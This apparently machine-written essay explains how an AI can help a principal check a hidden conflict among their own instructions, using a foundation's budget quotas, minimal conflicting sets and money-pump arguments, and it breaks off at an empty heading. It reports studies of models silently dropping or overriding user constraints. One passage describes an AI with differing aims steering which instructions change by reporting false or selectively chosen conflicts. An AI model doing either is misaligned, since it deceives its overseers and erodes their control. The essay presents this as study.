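# How an AI can show people a conflict in their own wishes that they cannot see

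## A conflict among wishes that the person holding them cannot see

Many people now give AI systems instructions that stay in force for months, such as how to word emails, which suppliers to avoid, and how to divide a budget. An AI system working through a long list of such instructions may find that they conflict, even though the people who wrote them see nothing wrong. The system then has to tell them that they have asked for something impossible and that their own requests are the cause. They can believe the system, dismiss what it says, or try to check it. Whether they can check it depends largely on what the explanation contains. Researchers in automated reasoning, planning software, argumentation, and the psychology of choice have all studied parts of this problem.

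The *principal* is the person or group that oversees an AI system and whose wishes the system is meant to carry out. "Wishes" covers instructions, preferences and rules. A *conflict*, also called an incoherence or inconsistency, is a set of one principal's wishes that no course of action can satisfy together. For example, someone who asks for an email with exactly five sentences and also at least ten has a conflict.

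A conflict among wishes is different from a wish that the facts make impossible. *Do GUI Agents Know When Not to Act?* (Huang, Ju and colleagues, 2026) makes this distinction for AI agents that operate a phone by looking at its screen. An instruction to press the delete button in order to save a file contradicts itself, whereas an instruction to press the red button fails only because every button on the screen is blue. The distinction is not always clear, since two meetings at nine o'clock, one in Paris and one in Tokyo, conflict only because nobody travels instantly. But it helps the principal know whether to look for the evidence in their own wishes or in facts that somebody else must supply.

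When someone changes their mind, only the new wish still applies. If they wanted weekly reports in March but have wanted monthly ones since June, an AI that holds both records should delete the older one because it is out of date. *MemConflict* (2026), a test of the memory systems that let assistants remember their users, distinguishes among information that changed over time, information that contradicts itself, and information that applies only under some condition. *When Personal Memory Has No Single Answer* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) adds a harder case, in which a person takes up a habit, drops it and takes it up again, so that even the newest record does not show what they want now.

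Disagreement within a group is a different case. If one trustee wants more money for schools and another wants less, each trustee's own wishes may be consistent. A conflict arises only once the group, acting as one principal, has adopted both positions, as when a board passes two contradictory motions in different years and never compares them.

### Why the conflict stays hidden

Conflicts among wishes often become harder to see over time. *CLASH* (2026), which introduces a system for finding contradictions across an organisation's policy documents, notes that different authors revise these policies over the years without keeping them consistent. The contradictions are rarely obvious, but the system found five real ones in the policies of a university and a federal personnel manual. Standing instructions for coding agents (AI systems that write and edit software) go out of date in a similar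 way. Xu and Wu (2026), in *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, cite a count across 441 company code repositories in which 73.8% of such files had never changed since they were first saved.

Conflicts are also harder to see when there are many instructions. Twelve instructions form 66 pairs and 495 groups of four, and some conflicts arise only when all four instructions in a group are combined, so checking pairs would miss them. In *Configuration Smells in AGENTS.md Files*, dos Santos, Costa and colleagues (2026) examined the instruction files of 100 popular open-source projects and confirmed contradictory instructions in 16. One file told the agent to place new components in one directory and elsewhere told it to create them in another. Of the files with contradictions, 81% had at least 200 lines, compared with 42% of all the files. Length may not be the cause, since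 an old and heavily edited project would tend to have both a long file and contradictions, but few people reread several hundred lines before adding another instruction.

A person can also miss a conflict because finding it takes many steps of inference. Seeing that "exactly five" conflicts with "at least ten" takes one step. When a conflict appears only after a dozen steps, a person can endorse every wish, and would endorse every step, without ever having worked through the whole sequence. People also tend to judge wishes one at a time, each in its own context. Someone asked about neglected regions thinks of those regions, and can easily answer without considering what else needs the same money.

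An invented case combines most of this. The director of a charitable foundation has given an AI system twelve standing instructions for its grants. Four of them are:

- At least 40% of the budget goes to the North.
- At least 35% of the budget goes to schools.
- At least 30% of the budget goes to charities' core costs, such as rent and salaries.
- No grant counts toward two of these quotas.

The director stated these four wishes months apart, among eight others on different matters. The AI reports that the four conflict. The director remembers each of them and would state each again, but does not see the conflict. A short sum settles whether they conflict, but somebody first has to know which four of the twelve to consider together.

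### The parts of a conflict claim

The AI's report contains three different kinds of claim. The *attribution* is the claim that the principal holds these wishes. The *derivation* shows that nothing can satisfy them together. The *consistency requirement* is the rule that the wishes supposedly break.

Attributing wishes to the director is harder than it sounds. It may be unclear whether "schools" includes nurseries, whether the director meant 40% as a minimum or a hope, and whether the ban on double counting still stands or applied only to last year's audit. The director is the authority on all of these questions. The AI's records may be better than the director's memory, but a record only shows what somebody said at the time, which may differ from what they want now.

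Derivation means taking the wishes as given and checking only whether some division of the budget meets them all, so nobody's standing matters. The director, an accountant or a small computer program can do the check, and they will all get the same answer if they do the sum correctly.

The principal decides whether the consistency requirement applies. For the quotas, the requirement is that all of them must be met within the same budget. This may seem too obvious to mention, but the director may object that the quotas were always supposed to compete with one another and that missing one by a little is fine. With preferences, the conflict depends more heavily on the requirement. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A has broken the rule that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C must prefer A to C. Pointing out the cycle proves that the preferences break the rule, but not that this person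 has to accept it.

An explanation can misread a wish or reason badly from it, and the two errors look different. If the reasoning is valid, the explanation still looks like a proof even when it starts from a misread wish. The *CLASH* experiments suggest how much misreading matters. When the language model that judged pairs of policy clauses could also use context from the surrounding documents, its false alarms fell from 29 to 5.

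### Verifying and deferring

People *verify* a claim when they accept it because they have checked the grounds for it, and *defer* when they accept it because of who or what makes it. Bansal, Vaughan and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges in Human-Agent Communication*, argue that users need a way to verify an agent's understanding of their goals as well as its plans and actions. Stating a goal achieves little if the agent has misunderstood it and the user cannot find out.

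Deference is often sensible, but it is a poor response to an AI's claim that its own principal is confused, because the claim lets the AI influence which instructions change. If the director's instructions cannot all stand, one of them has to change, and whoever found the problem is well placed to suggest which. An AI whose aims differed from the director's could report a conflict that does not exist, or choose from several real conflicts the one that puts an unwelcome instruction at fault. It could then get the instructions it wanted, and the director would be grateful. It could do this without false arithmetic, by reading one wish slightly strictly.

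Unintentional errors can do the same damage. Dos Santos and colleagues used a lightweight language model to detect contradictory instructions. It flagged 28 files, but 12 of them contained no such contradiction when inspected. A project owner who deferred to the model would have rewritten sound instructions in those 12 files.

### Whether language models report the conflicts

A person can check a conflict in their wishes only if the AI mentions it. Measurements from 2025 and 2026 show that language models, the systems behind chatbots and most current agents, often do not mention such conflicts.

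*ConInstruct* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark, or standard test, for such conflicts. The researchers wrote 100 requests by hand, for things like emails, stories and plans, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o add six kinds of constraint to each, such as length, format and required phrases. GPT-4o then wrote further constraints that contradicted the existing ones, and human annotators corrected the results. This gave 864 instructions with exactly one conflict each.

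When the researchers asked whether an instruction contained a conflict, the best models did well. DeepSeek-R1 scored 91.5% and Anthropic's Claude-4.5-Sonnet 87.3% on the F1 score, which penalises both missed conflicts and false alarms and has a maximum of 100%. But when the researchers gave the models the instruction to carry out, most carried it out. When there were one or two conflicts, GPT-4o did not mention them in 97.5% of its answers. Claude-4.5-Sonnet told the user about conflicts more often than the other five models in this part of the study, but still in only 45% of cases. It asked for clarification in 36% and chose a resolution and said so in 9%. A model that doesn't mention a conflict still has to drop something, and it was more likely to keep constraints that came later in the text, which is a poor way to decide between two things a person wants.

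He and colleagues also tried a prompt that told models to look for conflicts and ask about them.

| Model | Silent about a real conflict, without the prompt | Asks about a real conflict, with the prompt | Asks about a conflict that does not exist, with the prompt |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 97% | 96% | 40% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 98% | 96% | 53% |
| Claude-3.5-Sonnet | 78% | 82% | 28% |
| Claude-3.5-Haiku | 93% | 84% | 22% |

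The last column is the dangerous one for a principal who defers. These models are from 2024 and the rates have probably changed since, but there is no obvious reason for the trade-off between silence and false alarms to disappear.

Lee, Kum and colleagues (2026), in *Silent Arbitration*, found the same gap between recognising a conflict and telling the user about it in five small to mid-sized models. They assigned each model two opposed roles with equal authority, such as risk-seeking and risk-averse. Then they gave it either an ordinary task, such as deciding whether to bet a day's income at the races, or a direct question about whether the roles were compatible. When asked directly, the models named a conflict or at least a tension in 96% of answers. On the tasks, half the answers mentioned neither, and only 7% stated that the model could not fully meet both demands. Even among answers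 that looked like compromises, 35% leaned to one side. All eight pairs of roles were opposed by design, so the 96% figure does not show how often these models would find a tension between roles that fit together. The figure also needs some caution because "introvert and extravert" is a looser contradiction than a request for both five sentences and ten.

Agents that act can disclose a conflict even less often than models that write an answer. In *Navigating Epistemic Parity in LLM Agents*, Pandey (2026) tested three freely downloadable models on 52 scenarios in which a user's remembered preference conflicted with a developer's procedure file. Across 1,383 runs, the agent disclosed nothing in 89%, named the contradiction in 5.1% and stopped to ask in 5.9%. Much of that silence comes from the format. An agent usually writes no text when it acts by sending a command to a tool, and it wrote none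 in 98.8% of the runs where it acted this way.

Pandey's scenarios involve two parties, a user and a developer, but one result still bears on the worry about replaced instructions. In some scenarios, the procedure file required an action that the user had forbidden, such as migrating a database without approval. GPT-OSS-20B followed the file in 28% of these runs. When Pandey added a general sentence that gave procedure files precedence, without mentioning safety or permissions, the figure rose to 90% and the model paused to ask less often.

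Huang and colleagues set a stricter standard for their phone-operating agents, which passed only if they stopped. On 822 self-contradictory instructions, GPT-5 stopped in 4.4% of cases and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 31.5%. A prompt to check feasibility before acting raised these figures to 50.6% and 58.5%. On ordinary tasks, the prompt left GPT-5's success rate unchanged and lowered Claude's by about two and a half points. Some agents mentioned the conflict in their reasoning but carried out the instruction anyway. The same gap between recognising a problem and acting on it appears with wishes that physics rules out. Yang (2026), in *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits*, tested 12 models on beams and spinning disks. A model could recognise a design as impossible when asked only about feasibility, yet return the same design as "solved" when asked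 for a full answer.

An AI can also lose part of the conflict from memory before it can report it. Yang and colleagues wrote 541 cases of conflicting personal memories and spread them over many conversations, much as the director's instructions arrive over many months. Of the four memory systems they tested, the best preserved the whole conflict in 91.7% of cases and the worst in 46.2%. Even when five language models received the complete records, each was worse at asking for the missing information than at the other four skills, including perceiving the conflict.

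How recent agents handle such conflicts seems to depend heavily on who made them. *AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks. When the user's requirements could not all be met, the larger GPT and Claude models generally explained why and offered an alternative, while Alibaba's Qwen models and especially Google's models more often changed or broke a requirement without making that clear. Xu and Wu found a larger difference in 40 small software projects whose instruction file contradicted the existing code. Anthropic's Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs and OpenAI's Codex CLI in 2 of 80, though Claude Code still followed the outdated file in most of its choices.

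Xu and Wu then added one sentence to the user's instructions that gave the code precedence and asked the agent to point out every inconsistency. Both agents reported conflicts in all 160 runs. A conflict between an outdated instruction and existing code is not quite a conflict between two wishes, and every project contained a conflict, so the experiment could not show how often the added sentence produces false reports. Still, getting a current agent to report conflicts may take little more than asking. All the runs were unattended, so no person had to decide whether a report was true.

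## Stating the wishes in words the principal accepts

Attribution starts from what the foundation's director has said, written or chosen in the past. It should end with a list of statements that the director has confirmed. An AI system could get there in four steps:

1. Collect the sources. The system keeps the email, minute or past decision behind each wish, with its date and the text around it.
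2. Write each wish as one statement that is either true or false of any given budget. "Support schools properly" fails this test, and "at least 35% of the budget goes to schools" passes it.
3. Put the statement into a formal version, meaning logical notation or code that software can reason with, and translate that version back into plain words.
4. Ask the director to confirm, correct or withdraw each statement separately, before mentioning any conflict.

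In the third step, the system has to translate back from the formal version alone. If it could also see the director's email, it might repeat the email, and the director would confirm a sentence that the proof does not use. It also helps to link each part of the formula to the words it came from in the user's sentence. *nl2spec* (Cosler, Hahn and colleagues, 2023) used language models to do this, so that the user could find and settle ambiguities.

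The director confirms the statements before hearing about the conflict, because that news would influence the answers. A director who has just heard that four instructions conflict may accept a wording because the AI seems to have worked everything out. A more irritated director may say that one of the quotas was only a rough aim. In both cases, the conclusion has influenced an answer that was supposed to support it. The order also makes it harder for an AI to read one wish slightly too strictly, since the director sees the stricter wording before knowing what follows from it.

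This takes time because the director has to go through all twelve instructions. Asking only about the four that conflict would reveal where the problem is. *Know Your Limits* (2026), a paper on legal reasoning, proposes a quicker method in which software finds the smallest set of extra assumptions that would change the verdict, and a lawyer decides only on those. For the foundation, that might leave only the question of whether the ban on double counting covers the budget. But the AI would choose and word that question knowing which answer produces a conflict.

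Separate confirmation has another drawback. People often don't notice an ambiguity until something depends on it, so the director may approve a sentence about double counting while thinking only of the audit. The director must therefore be able to correct a statement after seeing the conflict. The earlier answer should stay on record so everyone can see what changed and when.

The AI also has to keep using the confirmed list. *Residual Drift Dominates Contradiction in Multi-Turn Constraint Reasoning* (Kawada, 2026) tested four freely downloadable models on 816 scheduling, seating and logic problems, with new requirements added over four to ten turns. When a model's recorded requirements contradicted one another, one of the methods showed it a small conflicting subset and let it try again. Contradictions almost disappeared. In 98 to 100% of the remaining errors, the recorded list was consistent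 but the answer violated it, as when a scheduling assistant accepts that Bob is unavailable on Tuesday and later schedules him for that day. A person or a program therefore has to compare the proof and any later grants with the confirmed wording.

### How a mistranslation creates a conflict

Suppose the director's rule on double counting came from an email about last year's audit: "For the auditors, list each grant under one quota only." The AI recorded it as "No grant counts toward two of these quotas." Under the recorded rule, the foundation needs 40% of its budget for the North, another 35% for schools and another 30% for core costs. That adds up to 105%, so the recorded wishes conflict.

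The director's actual wishes don't conflict. Outside the audit, a grant to a school in the North counts toward both quotas. If 5% of the budget goes to such schools, the North and schools together need only 70%, which leaves exactly 30% for core costs. The AI's arithmetic was correct, and the conflict arose only because three words were missing from the start of the email.

*Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) defines two properties that help show which translation errors do this. The formal version of a wish is *sound* if it allows only outcomes the person would accept as meeting the wish, and *complete* if it allows all such outcomes. A program can't check either property without the person, because only the person knows which outcomes they would accept.

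Suppose every formal version on the list is complete, meaning that it allows every budget the original wish allows. Then any budget that satisfies all the wishes also satisfies all the formal versions. If no budget satisfies all the formal versions, none satisfies all the wishes, and the reported conflict is real. A false conflict therefore requires at least one translation that forbids something the person would accept. Translations that are too loose can hide real conflicts.

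The AI can give the director something specific to check by asking whether the sentence rules out any budget they would be happy with. This is more useful than asking "Is this what you meant?", which invites a quick yes.

### Mistranslated, or truly impossible?

An AI can look for such errors before it takes up the principal's time. In *From Errors to Proofs*, Sarkar (2026) had language models translate puzzles such as rosters and seating plans into constraints for a solver, a program that either finds a solution or proves that none exists. A report of "no solution" doesn't show whether the puzzle is impossible or the model added a constraint that the text never stated. Sarkar's system therefore found a minimal conflicting set of the model's constraints and sent it back, with a prompt to correct any constraint that misstated the puzzle or leave them all unchanged if the puzzle was impossible.

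In one roster for six workers, the seven conflicting constraints were the staffing requirement for the last day and a limit on each worker's shifts. The model detected that it had made the staffing requirement stricter than it was in the text. It relaxed the requirement, and the solver found a valid roster.

The benchmark had 77 problems, 14 of them impossible. DeepSeek-V3.2 presented a false solution to 11 of the 14 (79%) when told only that the solver had found nothing, but to just one (7%) when shown the conflicting set. A typical failure involved colouring four regions, each bordering all the others, with three colours. After the bare message, the model weakened the rule about neighbours and returned a map in which two neighbours shared a colour. Given the conflicting set, it judged the rule correct, kept it and reported the puzzle impossible. DeepSeek invented no solutions when it answered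 directly, without a solver, so the uninformative message seems to have caused the false ones. The other model, Gemma 4, invented none under either kind of feedback, and its accuracy barely differed (88.3% and 89.6%).

Gemma's first translations gave the right result on every problem in six of the seven types of puzzle. In the seventh, duty rosters, none did, and feedback raised the success rate only to 33%. The rosters required the model to count across a whole schedule. The foundation's quotas are also totals over many grants, so its wishes may be closer to the rosters than to the other puzzles.

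A bigger difference between the puzzles and the foundation is that Sarkar's texts stated every constraint, so a model could answer the question by rereading the text. The director's records may not settle whether the ban covers the budget, in which case the model has to ask the director. This method also doesn't catch a constraint that the model forgot, since an omission doesn't produce a conflict.

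### How faithfully models translate

*Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) lists several ways language models mistranslate sentences into formulas, including reading too much into a sentence, fitting the formula to the common case, and leaving out part of it. Some sentences also have no single correct formal version.

The most careful measurements come from mathematics. Lean is a language for writing mathematics that a proof checker can test, but it accepts any well-formed statement, even one the user did not mean. In *Beyond Compilation*, Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues (2026) gave several systems 227 statements from university textbooks to translate into Lean. An agent built around GPT-5.2 produced well-formed Lean for 87.2% of them, but two language models acting as judges accepted only 57.7% of the 227 as faithful. Human reviewers confirmed that most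 of the gap, 23.8 of 29.5 percentage points, was real mistranslation. An agent that keeps editing a statement until Lean accepts it can easily change the meaning. Access to Lean's error messages raised the share of well-formed statements by 49 points on average, but nearly half of that gain came from statements judged unfaithful.

Newer models do much better. With GPT-5.2 as the only judge, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each had 83% of the statements accepted, compared with 21% for GPT-5.2 working without tools. The 83% figure understates how well they did. Two AI systems other than the judge, one of them Opus 5.5, reviewed the 54 rejections and attributed only 4 to translation errors and most of the rest to mistakes by the judge.

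Zhang and colleagues explain this with a calculation. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good translations and wrongly accepts 10% of bad ones. If 30% of the translations are bad, 79% of the rejections are correct. If only 1% are bad, just 8% of the rejections are correct, and a principal who had to answer a question about every rejected translation would mostly be dealing with false alarms.

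Textbook theorems are far more precise than most instructions, and the models may have seen these in training. Laws are a closer comparison because they have exceptions and loosely defined terms. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) describes an attempt to find an inconsistency in the US tax code in this way. The language models produced usable code, but it had many errors, and the results depended strongly on the prompt.

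In *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair*, Amrollahi, Lopez and Barrett (2026) tested back-translation on 150 Texas traffic rules and 77 wildlife rules. A model formalized a rule, translated the result into plain English and then formalized that English. A solver searched for any case where the two formal versions differed. They matched for 45 to 67% of the rules at first, depending on the model and the area of law, and for up to 95% after the best repair procedure. Rules with exceptions were among those that were hard to repair. The plain-English version tended to turn the exception into a positive requirement, and the second formal version then reversed its meaning.

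The two formal versions can match even when the translation has lost part of the meaning. If the first translation drops a condition, the plain-English version lacks it too, and the second formal version will match the first. The director's rule would still pass after losing "for the auditors." To catch such losses, someone has to compare the plain-English version with the original. Amrollahi and colleagues had a small language model do this, and it flagged changes in meaning in about 16% of the matching rules, although such models are unreliable on legal text. The director would probably do better because the director wrote the email.

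Comparing translations by different models can expose some of the remaining errors. Vernie and Grabmair (2026), in *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them*, had nine models formalize ten provisions of EU law. For each pair of formal versions, a solver listed the cases that the two would decide differently, and a language model turned some of these into short stories for a lawyer to judge. About half of the pairs similar enough to compare differed on at least one case. In one story, a company sells police a system that infers people's race from their faces. Four models' versions banned it and four allowed it, because the models had formalized an exception for law enforcement differently. Legal commentators also disagree about that exception. In another story, the versions differed because one model had mistakenly required two conditions where the law needs only one. The comparison will not find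 a mistake that every model makes.

### What a principal's "yes" is worth

People are poor at checking formal rules, even when the rules are translated into plain English. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, asked 62 people, some of them trained in formal methods, whether given sets of rules would always lead a team of robots to win a game of capture the flag. They had three answers to choose from and were right 45% of the time. They leaned toward approving the rules and were almost as confident when they were wrong. Rewriting the formulas in English made no significant difference.

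Their task was harder than the director's, because they had to foresee everything that a set of rules allowed, while the director mainly has to recognise a wish. But a tendency to approve would still let a mistranslated wish through. *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) points out that a tool will apply a rule that its user has misunderstood, and nothing in the process stops it.

Concrete cases like Vernie and Grabmair's may help, because they make people apply a rule rather than just agree with it. The AI could ask the director, "A grant pays for new classrooms in the North. In this year's budget, may it count toward both quotas?" A director who says yes has rejected the AI's version of the rule, perhaps without noticing. A single answer that agrees with the AI's version is weak evidence for it, since a wrong translation can still give the right result in most cases. Vernie and Grabmair's study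 had no human participants, so it does not show how well people judge such cases.

### Stated wishes and wishes inferred from choices

People don't put all their wishes into words. A director who has refused every request for building work probably has a rule about buildings, and an AI could infer it from the refusals. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) compared such inferences with written instructions. The 267 participants chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, then wrote instructions for an AI that would choose for them. One copy of Claude Opus 4.5 received a participant's choices, another received the instructions, and both predicted that participant's choices on 13 new pairs.

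The copy given the choices was right 74% of the time, and the copy given the instructions was right 71% of the time. With no information about the person, Claude was right 65% of the time, so the choices added nine points and the instructions six. Two well-selected choices were as useful as the whole written prompt. Participants were also bad at judging which method suited them. Excluding ties, 56% picked the more accurate copy, which is not significantly better than guessing.

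The comparison somewhat favours choices, because it scores both methods by how well they predict further choices. If someone makes a careless choice they would later regret, an AI that predicts it is marked correct without having learned what the person wants. An inferred rule is also a generalisation that the person has never endorsed, so if it clashes with something they said, the AI should ask them about it before reporting a conflict.

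When Ellis and Huang had Claude write the instructions from a participant's choices, the predictions based on them were right 73% of the time, about as good as predictions made directly from the choices. This suggests that an AI could infer a wish from past decisions, write it as a sentence and ask the principal to confirm it, as with any other wish. Ellis and Huang did not test whether participants would have agreed with the sentences Claude wrote.

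Without that step, the result may depend on which company's model is used. In about a quarter of cases, the choices and the instructions led to different predictions. When given both, Claude followed the instructions in 67% of these cases and GPT-5.4 in 49%. The instructions were also less informative for people who more often showed the Allais pattern, a well-known inconsistency in choices between gambles. So written statements may be least useful for the people whose choices an AI is most likely to call inconsistent.

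### The redescription objection

A person whose preferences seem inconsistent can reply that the AI has described the options too coarsely. Filipović (2024), in *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, discusses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, Rome to mountaineering, and mountaineering to staying at home. Cities bore him and mountains frighten him, but he thinks it cowardly to stay at home when he could have gone climbing. Splitting "staying at home" into two options, one cowardly and one not, removes the cycle. He likes home without cowardice best, then Rome, then mountaineering, and home with cowardice least.

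Baccelli and Mongin (2021), in *Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?*, discuss a similar case from the economist Amartya Sen. Someone offered three slices of cake takes the middle-sized one, but when offered only the two smaller slices, takes the smaller. Judged by size alone, these choices are inconsistent, because removing a slice the person didn't want changed their choice between the other two. The choices make sense if the person is too polite to take the largest slice. An AI that infers wishes from choices and records only the size of each slice would wrongly report an inconsistency.

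The problem with this defence is that it can explain away any cycle of preferences. Suppose someone prefers A to B, B to C and C to A. They can split A into two options, "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C". The first then ranks above B, B above C, and C above the second, so there is no cycle. If people may always redescribe their options this way, nobody can break the rule against cycles, and the rule no longer constrains their preferences.

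Broome counts two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them. Filipović objects that this rule is hard to apply. Suppose Maurice's reason is that he would feel silly watching a documentary about mountains at home after refusing to climb one. To decide whether feeling silly is a good enough reason, we must already know whether the preference is rational. Another drawback is that an AI using the rule would have to decide which of its principal's preferences are reasonable.

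Baccelli and Mongin prefer to judge each redescription by working it out fully with the tools of decision theory. The cake example passes this test, though imperfectly. The Allais choices fail it because a worked-out redescription can keep the rule or reproduce the choices, but not both.

An AI could set a fair limit for its report in a similar way. The principal may draw any distinction, but it then joins the confirmed list and applies everywhere. Maurice, for example, would have to agree that it is also cowardly to stay at home after refusing a sailing trip that frightens him. If he does, the AI should withdraw its report. Filipović's other character, Herb, prefers Fiat shares to Renault, Renault to Volkswagen and Volkswagen to Fiat, although all he wants is a high return. Herb can treat Fiat shares as a different option depending on what else is on offer, but the alternatives don't change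 what Fiat pays, so this distinction conflicts with his one confirmed aim.

A determined principal could still accept every odd implication, and then no one could show that their preferences are inconsistent. That seems tolerable, since the wishes are theirs and the AI would at least have learned what they are. The same test works for the director, who says that the ban on double counting was only for the audit. If so, earlier budgets probably let some grants count toward two quotas, and the foundation can check those budgets.

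## Small sets of wishes whose conflict can be checked by hand

Once the director has confirmed the list of wishes, the AI has to show that some of them conflict. A good report contains a *witness*, an object that shows a conflict exists and is easier to check than to find. Without one, the director would have to trust the AI's report that it searched every possible budget and found none that works. Similarly, few people could quickly find two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,633, but anyone can check that 89 and 97 do.

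The director only has to check the one group of instructions in the report, even if the AI had to search many groups to find it. The form of the witness, meaning the evidence that the wishes conflict, depends on whether the wishes are quotas, preferences, estimates or rules.

### Minimal conflicting sets

For quotas and similar requirements, the usual witness is a *minimal conflicting set*, a set of wishes that conflict but would stop conflicting if the principal dropped any one of them. Researchers in automated reasoning call this a minimal unsatisfiable subset. Strahl, Hall and colleagues (2024) used such sets in a prototype for Airbus that assigns teams of workers to tasks. When no assignment meets every requirement, the prototype shows the planner which requirements conflict.

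A simple procedure finds one such set. Lera-Leri, Bistaffa and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Constraint Reasoning to Build Graphical Explanations for Mixed-Integer Linear Programming*, list it under the name "deletion filter":

1. Remove one wish from the list.
2. Test whether the remaining wishes still conflict.
3. If they do, leave the wish out for good. If the conflict has disappeared, put the wish back.
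4. Go on to the next wish, until every wish has had its turn.

On the foundation's twelve instructions, this takes twelve tests.

| Wish removed | Budget share that the remaining quotas need | What happens to the wish |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Each of the eight other instructions in turn | 40 + 35 + 30 = 105% | Stays out |
| At least 40% to the North | 35 + 30 = 65% | Goes back |
| At least 35% to schools | 40 + 30 = 70% | Goes back |
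| At least 30% to core costs | 40 + 35 = 75% | Goes back |
| No double counting | 40%, if it all pays core costs of schools in the North | Goes back |

The four wishes that were put back are the minimal conflicting set. The conflict needs each of them, because a wish is put back only if the others on the list at that moment can all be satisfied together, and removing more wishes later can't make those others conflict.

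To check the conflict, the director only needs to see that the ban on double counting means the three quotas must be added, and that they add up to 105%. The last four rows of the table show that every instruction in the set is needed for the conflict. The proof doesn't depend on those rows, but if the AI included an instruction that plays no part in the conflict, the director might drop that one by mistake.

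The sum also relies on a limit the director never stated as a wish, namely that the foundation can't spend more than 100% of its budget. Vasileiou, Yeoh and colleagues (2024), in *On Generating Monolithic and Model Reconciling Explanations in Probabilistic Scenarios*, distinguish "hard" statements, which must always hold, from "soft" ones, which may give way. The AI should list the hard statements it used, because the director may know that one of them can give way. For example, a foundation with reserves could spend 105% of this year's budget.

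Even experts can include too much in a conflicting set. *Optimal Correction Sets for Provable Redress of Contestable Causal Discovery* (Russo, Mazzotta and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that infers causes from statistical tests, here on simulated data about education, race, occupation and income. Its tests found that education and occupation are related, but not once income is held fixed. That means the relation runs through income, so occupation and income must be related too. Another test found that they are not. The program drew a causal diagram anyway and kept no record of which finding it had ignored. The paper also lists a fourth finding as part of this conflict, that education and income are related, but the other three conflict without it, so the deletion procedure would remove it.

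A minimal conflicting set shows what is wrong, and a *correction set* shows what would fix it. It is a group of wishes whose removal ends every conflict, and it contains no wish that the principal could have kept. With only the one conflict, the foundation has four correction sets, each consisting of a single wish. The relation between the two kinds of set becomes more interesting if the director adds a thirteenth instruction, that at least 65% of the budget must go to regions other than the North. The ban on double counting covers only the three original quotas, so a grant to a school outside the North can count toward both the schools quota and the new one. There are now two minimal conflicting sets:

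- the North, schools, core costs and the ban on double counting (105%);
- the North and the other regions (40 + 65 = 105%).

Dropping the quota for the North ends both conflicts. To keep that quota, the director has to drop the quota for the other regions and one of three other wishes (schools, core costs or the ban). So there are again four correction sets, one with a single wish and three with two wishes each.

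Every correction set takes at least one wish from every minimal conflicting set and includes no wish that it could do without. Mathematicians call this a *minimal hitting set*. A correction set must break up every minimal conflicting set because any list that still contains one is in conflict, and any list that conflicts contains at least one. Conversely, the minimal conflicting sets are exactly the minimal hitting sets of the correction sets. Vasileiou and colleagues credit this result to the computer scientist Raymond Reiter, who published it in 1987.

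The director can therefore end all the conflicts by dropping a single wish that appears in every minimal conflicting set, such as the quota for the North. That doesn't mean the director should drop it, since it may be the wish that matters most.

### Preference cycles

When the wishes are preferences, the witness can be a cycle. Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) begins with an academic who has been offered a job and is discussing three possible contracts with the dean:

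| Contract | Post | Salary |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | Full professor | $5,000 |
| B | Associate professor | $5,500 |
| C | Assistant professor | $6,000 |

The academic prefers A to B and B to C, because in each case the higher rank costs only $500. But they prefer C to A, because $1,000 outweighs the prestige. These three preferences form a cycle. They are a minimal conflicting set because any two of them fit into a single ranking.

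The academic can check all this in a few seconds and still ask what is wrong with having such preferences. The traditional answer is the *money pump*. The academic starts with contract A, and the dean offers to replace it with C for a $20 bribe. The academic prefers C, so they pay. For the same reason, they pay another $20 to replace C with B, and $20 more to replace B with A. The academic now has the original contract and is $60 poorer, and the dean can make the same offers again.

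The philosopher Frederic Schick objected in 1986 that someone who sees where the trades lead won't go along with them. Given their preferences, this person would accept the first trade but refuse the second. If they got as far as the third offer, they would accept it, so accepting the second would leave them with A and $60 poorer, which they like less than keeping C. Since they would refuse the second offer, the first amounts to getting C for $20, and they accept. The pump therefore stops after one fee, which they paid for a contract they wanted.

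Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, replied with a sequence of offers that works even on someone who knows all of it in advance. The academic again holds contract A. The dean makes each offer only if the academic has refused the one before:

1. Pay $20 to keep A.
2. Exchange A for B.
3. Exchange A for C.

At the third offer, the academic would take C. So if they refuse the second offer, they will end up with C. They prefer B to C, so they would accept the second offer. This means that if they refuse the first offer, they will end up with B. They would rather pay $20 and have A than have B, so they pay to keep a contract they already had.

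An older reply to Schick had the exploiter repeat every refused offer. It assumed that people would keep trusting their own rationality even after choosing irrationally, which is doubtful. The newer sequence doesn't need this assumption because every offer the academic would accept ends the trading. If differences of one cent don't break the cycle, a longer sequence of the same kind can cost the academic more than a million dollars.

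Few people will ever meet such a dean, and anyone who does can decline to trade. Gustafsson replies that the argument is a criticism of the preferences, and the loss only shows what is wrong with them. The academic could keep A for free by refusing all three offers, and fails to do so only because the cycle would lead them to accept a later one. This is a good argument for the rule against cycles, but a principal can understand it and still reject the rule. An AI should therefore report the cycle, which is a fact about the principal's preferences that they can check, separately from the money pump, which is an argument that they should care about the cycle. Presenting the money pump as a prediction that they will lose money would be misleading.

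The amount that a pump could extract also roughly indicates how serious an inconsistency is. *Tractable Estimation of the Money Pump Index* (2026) describes a shopper who pays 11 for one basket of goods when a second basket costs 8. On another occasion, the same shopper pays 9 for the second basket when the first costs 7. Each time, they pass over a cheaper basket that they pay extra for on the other occasion. The price differences, 3 and 2, add up to 5 of the 20 spent. The shopper's tastes may have changed between the two purchases, and an AI would have to ask about that before calling them inconsistent.

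### Incoherent probabilities

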